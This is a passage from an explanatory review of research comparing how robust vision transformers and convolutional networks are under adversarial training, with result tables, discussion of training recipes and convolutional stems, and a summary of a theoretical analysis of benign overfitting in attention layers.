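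ViT-B and DeiT-S also needed gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient used in each weight update. On CIFAR-10, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% with clipping, but both scored 10% without it, no better than random guessing among ten classes. Swin-B lost at most one percentage point without clipping, and clipping made little difference to the convolutional networks.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the models that Mo and colleagues trained. All of them started from ImageNet weights.

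| Model | Type | CIFAR-10 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 49.0 | 61.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Convolutional | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| ViT-S | ViT | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| ViT-B | ViT | 49.1 | 67.0 |
| Swin-Ti | Hybrid | 44.0 | 71.8 |
| Swin-S | Hybrid | 44.9 | 73.8 |

The ranking on CIFAR-10 is nearly reversed on Imagenette. Swin-Ti, which is close to ResNet-50 in size, trails it by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and leads it by 11 on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues suspect that Swin's built-in assumptions about scale suit large photographs but not tiny ones. If so, the transformer that does best on photographs leads because it has a stronger inductive bias than a plain ViT. The plain ViT-S is only 1.8 points ahead of ResNet-50 on Imagenette. The scores there are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images, far too few to establish such a lead. The transformers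 also benefited from CutMix and mixup, while the convolutional networks used a default recipe.

How easily a network trains can affect its robustness more than its design does. ConViT is a hybrid whose attention starts out with a preference for nearby patches. Its base-size version reached 34.2% on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. Mo and colleagues weakened the training attack in the early epochs by leaving random attention layers out of the attack's gradient and removing the perturbation from random patches. The same network then reached 49.3%, almost level with ViT-B. With only the standard results, readers could have wrongly attributed the 15-point deficit to ConViT's local bias instead of to difficulty early in training.

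On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to four grey levels, this gentler start raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6% and Swin-B's from 37.9% to 38.6%. The best published result at the time was 38.1%, from a WideResNet-50-2. Mo and colleagues could train for only ten epochs, so these figures probably understate what the transformers can do.

### Lighter augmentation

ViTs usually need heavy data augmentation in ordinary training, which is commonly thought to make up for their weak inductive bias. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found that heavy augmentation hurts under adversarial training. Their recipe uses only crops, flips and colour changes, applies ten times the usual weight decay, and raises the attack radius gradually over the first ten epochs. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack with an attack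 radius of four grey levels.

| Model | Type | Usual recipe (%) | Light recipe (%) | Clean, light recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | ViT | 32.7 | 37.9 | 66.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | Hybrid | 28.7 | 41.8 | 72.3 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Neither | 34.1 | 34.7 | 66.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | training failed | 44.4 | 71.6 |

XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, and PoolFormer replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring tokens. PoolFormer was trained with the usual weight decay because its training collapsed with the larger one. Lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 of XCiT's 13.1-point gain.

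With the light recipe, DeiT-S moves 2.4 points ahead of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50. This does not show that transformers are more robust in general, because ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network trained the same way, is 6.5 points ahead of DeiT-S. ConvNeXt-T is somewhat larger, with 29 million weights against 22 million, but needs slightly less computation per image. Debenedetti and colleagues tuned the recipe on a small XCiT, which is a transformer, so the tuning did not favour the convolutional network.

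They link the benefit of a gradually increasing radius to weak inductive bias. The argument about augmentation doesn't depend on that premise, though, since heavy augmentation made training fail altogether for ConvNeXt, which has a strong inductive bias. They also suggest that the attack already makes each image harder to learn from, and that heavy augmentation uses up capacity the network needs to resist the attack. This explanation applies to both transformers and convolutional networks.

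Debenedetti and colleagues also found that, throughout training, attacks with few steps worked better against their XCiT than against a conventional convolutional network or an XCiT trained with the usual recipe. This may be because their XCiT's gradients stayed accurate over a greater distance, which would be a form of smoothness. If so, the training recipe matters at least as much as the architecture, since the same architecture lacked this property with the usual recipe.

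Their robustness figures are unlikely to come from gradient masking. Of 5,000 test images, 2,345 survived the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack, the third part broke one more, and the gradient-free Square Attack broke none. (The count would imply 46.9% accuracy, not the reported 41.8%, so it may come from a different version of the model.)

### Convolution in front of a ViT

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the linear map that turns patches into tokens, the part of the ViT that matters most to the weak-bias account, with a convolutional stem. The stem has four three-by-three convolutions, each of which halves the width and height of the feature map and is followed by layer normalisation and GELU. An image 224 pixels wide still becomes 14 by 14 tokens, but small kernels process every pixel first, and neighbouring tokens depend on overlapping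 regions of the image. For ViT-S, the stem adds 3% to the number of weights and 8% to the computation.

They made a similar change to ConvNeXt-T, which starts with 4×4-pixel patches, and to Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. The latter is a useful control because it is built like a ViT but uses convolution instead of attention. It cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, keeps the same number of tokens throughout, and has about as many weights as ViT-S.

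Both results columns below show accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to four grey levels. The first is for 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with only random crops as augmentation. The second is for the full recipe, which starts from an ordinarily trained network, adds heavy augmentation and runs for 300 epochs.

| Model | From random weights (%) | Full recipe (%) | Clean, full recipe (%) |
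|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 44.0 | 69.2 |
| ViT-S with stem | 34.4 | 48.1 | 72.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 44.2 | 69.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 33.5 | 45.9 | 70.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 48.6 | 72.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 37.6 | 49.5 | 72.7 |

ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S differ by at most 0.2 points in either column. With 5,000 test images, sampling error is about 1.4 points, so replacing attention with convolution made no measurable difference to robustness here. Of the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to changing attention alone. With the stem, the attention version leads by 2.2 points under the full recipe, but a single training run of each is weak evidence for a difference of that size.

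The ordinary ConvNeXt-T, which shrinks its feature maps in stages, is 4 to 5 points ahead of both designs without the stem. It is also about 30% larger, so size may explain part of the lead. Either way, this hierarchy, which a ViT lacks, does not visibly reduce robustness.

Whether light augmentation is best also depends on the rest of the training recipe. When training started from an ordinarily trained network, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 4.9 points and left ViT-S almost unchanged. The best weight decay depends just as much on the recipe. When Singh and colleagues tried the value that Debenedetti and colleagues had found best in their own recipe, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a stem fell from 47.5% to 27.5%.

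### Can the weak-bias account absorb this?

Shao and colleagues predicted that putting convolutional layers in front of a transformer would raise clean accuracy but lower robustness, and their hybrids fit that prediction under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, however, adding these layers raises both. Defenders of the explanation behind the prediction can respond in several ways.

The inductive-bias explanation could be limited to ordinary training. Small kernels make fine, fragile patterns easy to learn, but adversarial training penalizes a network for using them, so the kernels no longer do harm. This narrower explanation is reasonable and fits the hybrids as well as the stems. But it is no longer a claim that weak inductive bias makes an architecture robust, only a claim about which features a network learns when nothing in training discourages the fragile ones. It also doesn't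 explain why the stem adds 4 points instead of merely ceasing to hurt.

Convolutional stems make ordinary training of ViTs more stable, and adversarial training is harder still, so the stem might improve robustness simply by helping the optimiser. If so, its benefit should shrink with a better starting point and longer training. For ViT-S, the stem added 2.6 points from random weights, 5.2 after ordinary pre-training and 4.1 at the end of the full recipe. Easier optimisation may contribute, but the gain doesn't look like one that better training would remove.

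Extra training of the stem models does not explain the gain either. Singh and colleagues gave these models up to 100 additional epochs of ordinary training because no pre-trained versions existed. But when they skipped this step for ViT-S and gave it an untrained stem, it still reached 43.3%, compared with 39.2% for the standard patch layer. A stem that added only about 2% to the computation reached 41.1%, so the extra computation is not the main reason for the gain.

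Nobody has tested the same component under both ordinary and adversarial training. Shao and colleagues' hybrids used a ResNet or a token-merging module, both quite different from a stem of four plain convolutions, and the models they compared also differed in other ways. Perhaps a simple stem would not reduce robustness under ordinary training. Singh and colleagues started from two ordinarily trained versions of ViT-S, a public model without the stem and a version with the stem that they had trained from the public model's weights. The two versions' clean accuracies differed by about a point or less. Running AutoAttack on both at a radius of 0.001 would test the prediction more cleanly than any comparison of public hybrids, even though the version with the stem had extra training.

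Singh and colleagues shrank the first kernel of ConvNeXt-T's stem from seven pixels to five and then three. Accuracy against perturbations of up to four grey levels changed little, at 47.6%, 47.4% and 46.2%, but accuracy against perturbations limited by their Euclidean length rose from 38.8% to 44.2% and 47.8%. If small kernels caused a weakness that outlasts adversarial training, this second accuracy should have fallen. However, the difference between five and three pixels became negligible when both versions started from ordinary pre-training.

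The smoothness account also fits the evidence poorly. Szymkowiak and colleagues found a longer linear range in an adversarially trained ViT-S than in a ConvNeXt-T, but both Debenedetti and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found the standard ConvNeXt-T more robust than the ViT-S.

### Attacks that training did not include

The comparison between architectures changes when the test attack is of a different kind from the training attack. Singh and colleagues trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, then tested against attacks with two other limits. The first limits the Euclidean length of the change to 2, which would alter every pixel value by about 1.3 grey levels if spread evenly, but the attacker may concentrate it on fewer pixels. The second limits the total absolute change to 75, which is enough to turn 75 pixel values from black to white. They also tested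 the two networks that had tied in Bai and colleagues' study.

| Model | Four grey levels (%) | Euclidean length 2 (%) | Total change 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU, from Bai and colleagues | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| DeiT-S, from Bai and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S with stem | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
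| ViT-B with stem | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

DeiT-S and the ResNet tied under the limit of four grey levels, but they are 23 points apart under the Euclidean limit. DeiT-S was therefore "no more robust than a ResNet" only against the attack it had trained against.

Convolution itself does not explain the ResNet's weakness. ConvNeXt-T, which is also convolutional, is as robust as ViT-S when neither has a stem, and adding a stem of small convolutions at the front improves either model by 10 to 13 points. At the larger size, the transformer is ahead. ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 7 points under the Euclidean limit and 9 under the total limit when both have stems, and by 4 and 9 points without stems after 50 epochs.

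This is the best evidence in these studies that ViTs keep an advantage after adversarial training, but the advantage is modest. It appears in the base models and hardly at all in the small ones, and training against the same attack used in testing may remove it. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained small models against perturbations of Euclidean length 3, DeiT-S reached 36.2% accuracy at that length, compared with 35.6% for Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 design and 41.4% for ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues do not settle why the convolutional stem helps so much against unseen attacks. Neither the smoothness explanation nor the weak-bias explanation predicts that convolution would improve a ViT in the setting where the ViT does best.

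### Current standings

Convolutional networks and transformers have both led RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When Debenedetti and colleagues submitted their work, its most robust ImageNet model at four grey levels was a WideResNet-50-2 with 38.1%, and their large XCiT reached 47.6%. By the time of Singh and colleagues, the leader was a ViT-B with 53.5%, and their ConvNeXt-B reached 56.3%. In concurrent work, another group obtained 56.2% with a Swin-B and 55.8% with a ConvNeXt-B. Among networks with 87 to 89 million weights trained for at least 250 epochs, accuracies from plain ViT to ConvNeXt then differed by less than three points.

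More recent figures come from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, who compared robust classifiers with human judgments and needed strong examples of each family. On 1,000 ImageNet images at four grey levels, the scores under AutoAttack were:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
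| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |

Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are almost the same size, and with 1,000 images a gap of 2.2 points could be chance. ViT-B/16 has fewer than half as many weights, so its 10-point deficit says little about attention. The ResNet had a shorter schedule as well as the fewest weights. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L also had a strong presence on RobustBench when Reznik and colleagues consulted it in February 2025. Seven of its 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models were these two networks, their smaller versions, or models built on them. One is a transformer and the other a convolutional network, but both process images locally and in stages. *An adversarially robust ImageNet model in 2025 was therefore less likely to be a plain ViT than the early comparisons would suggest.*

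Plain ViTs still compare well with older convolutional networks. In the 2025 benchmark of EasyRobust, a library of robust training code and models, ViT-S/16 leads ResNet50 by 4.3 points of robust accuracy. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the library's first ViT-S was trained with the heavy augmentation that they found harmful, so the ViT may lead despite its training recipe. But ResNet50 is a weak baseline for judging convolution in general, since ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, beats both models by a wide margin.

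The ranking changes again when models are fine-tuned on new tasks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of network, pre-training and training loss after five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Combinations using ConvNeXt-T or ResNet50 take the first four places, followed by DeiT-S and ViT-B. The top four had all been adversarially trained before fine-tuning, but the two transformers had not. DeiT-S and ViT-B rank above a ConvNeXt-T that had only ordinary pre-training on a larger dataset, so the ranking mostly shows the benefit of starting from a robust model.

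### When overfitting does no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies what adversarial training must do to an attention layer, using a simplified model that can be analysed exactly. Experiments on trained networks cannot establish this. A network overfits when it learns its training images completely, including their noise. The overfitting is benign if the network still does well on new images.

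In their model, an image consists of M patches. One patch contains a signal, which is a fixed vector μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. These two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. The remaining patches are random noise perpendicular to both signals. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, and the attacker may move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ.

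Two quantities determine the outcome. One is τ relative to ‖μ‖. The other combines the number of training images N with the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d the number of values in a patch. The theorem distinguishes two ranges of attack:

- If τ is at most of the order of ‖μ‖ / log d_h, where d_h is the width of the queries and keys, and N · SNR² is above some constant, attention learns to pick out the signal patch much as it does in ordinary training.
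- If τ is larger but still below the order of ‖μ‖, the attack cancels what attention would have learned. The attention weights stay nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear model. It needs M times as many training steps, and N · SNR² has to exceed a much higher threshold, which grows as the target training loss shrinks.

Because the SNR enters as a square, halving it means that the network needs four times as many images. In both ranges, the training loss under attack falls to its target, and the error on new images under attack is at most

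exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. Suppose that C · d · SNR² is 20. With τ at half the signal's length, the bound is 0.7%. At nine-tenths it is 82%, which guarantees almost nothing. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal patch entirely, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues prove that no classifier can then have an error below 25%. The same reasoning applies to limits on single pixel values. An attack of four grey levels can erase a pattern with a strength of four grey levels, but it leaves four-fifths of a pattern with a strength of 20.

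In experiments on artificial data with 2 to 22 training images, the boundary between success and failure lay where N · SNR² was constant, as the theorem predicts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report consistent results on small real images with added noise, including with a full ViT-B.

The theory directly compares a ViT with working attention to the same ViT reduced to a linear model, so it does not show whether ViTs are more or less robust than convolutional networks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues note that their upper bound on training time is much smaller than an earlier one for convolutional networks, but the two bounds come from different proofs with different assumptions, and the smaller bound may only reflect a tighter proof.

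The simplified data also leave out the image properties that the two explanations disagree about. The noise patches are independent of one another, so a built-in assumption that neighbouring patches are related does not help a network. The noise also never predicts the label, so there are no fragile but useful features that one architecture might learn and another ignore. To compare architectures, the theory would need images with related neighbouring patches and fragile but useful features, and an analysis of a convolutional network on the same data.
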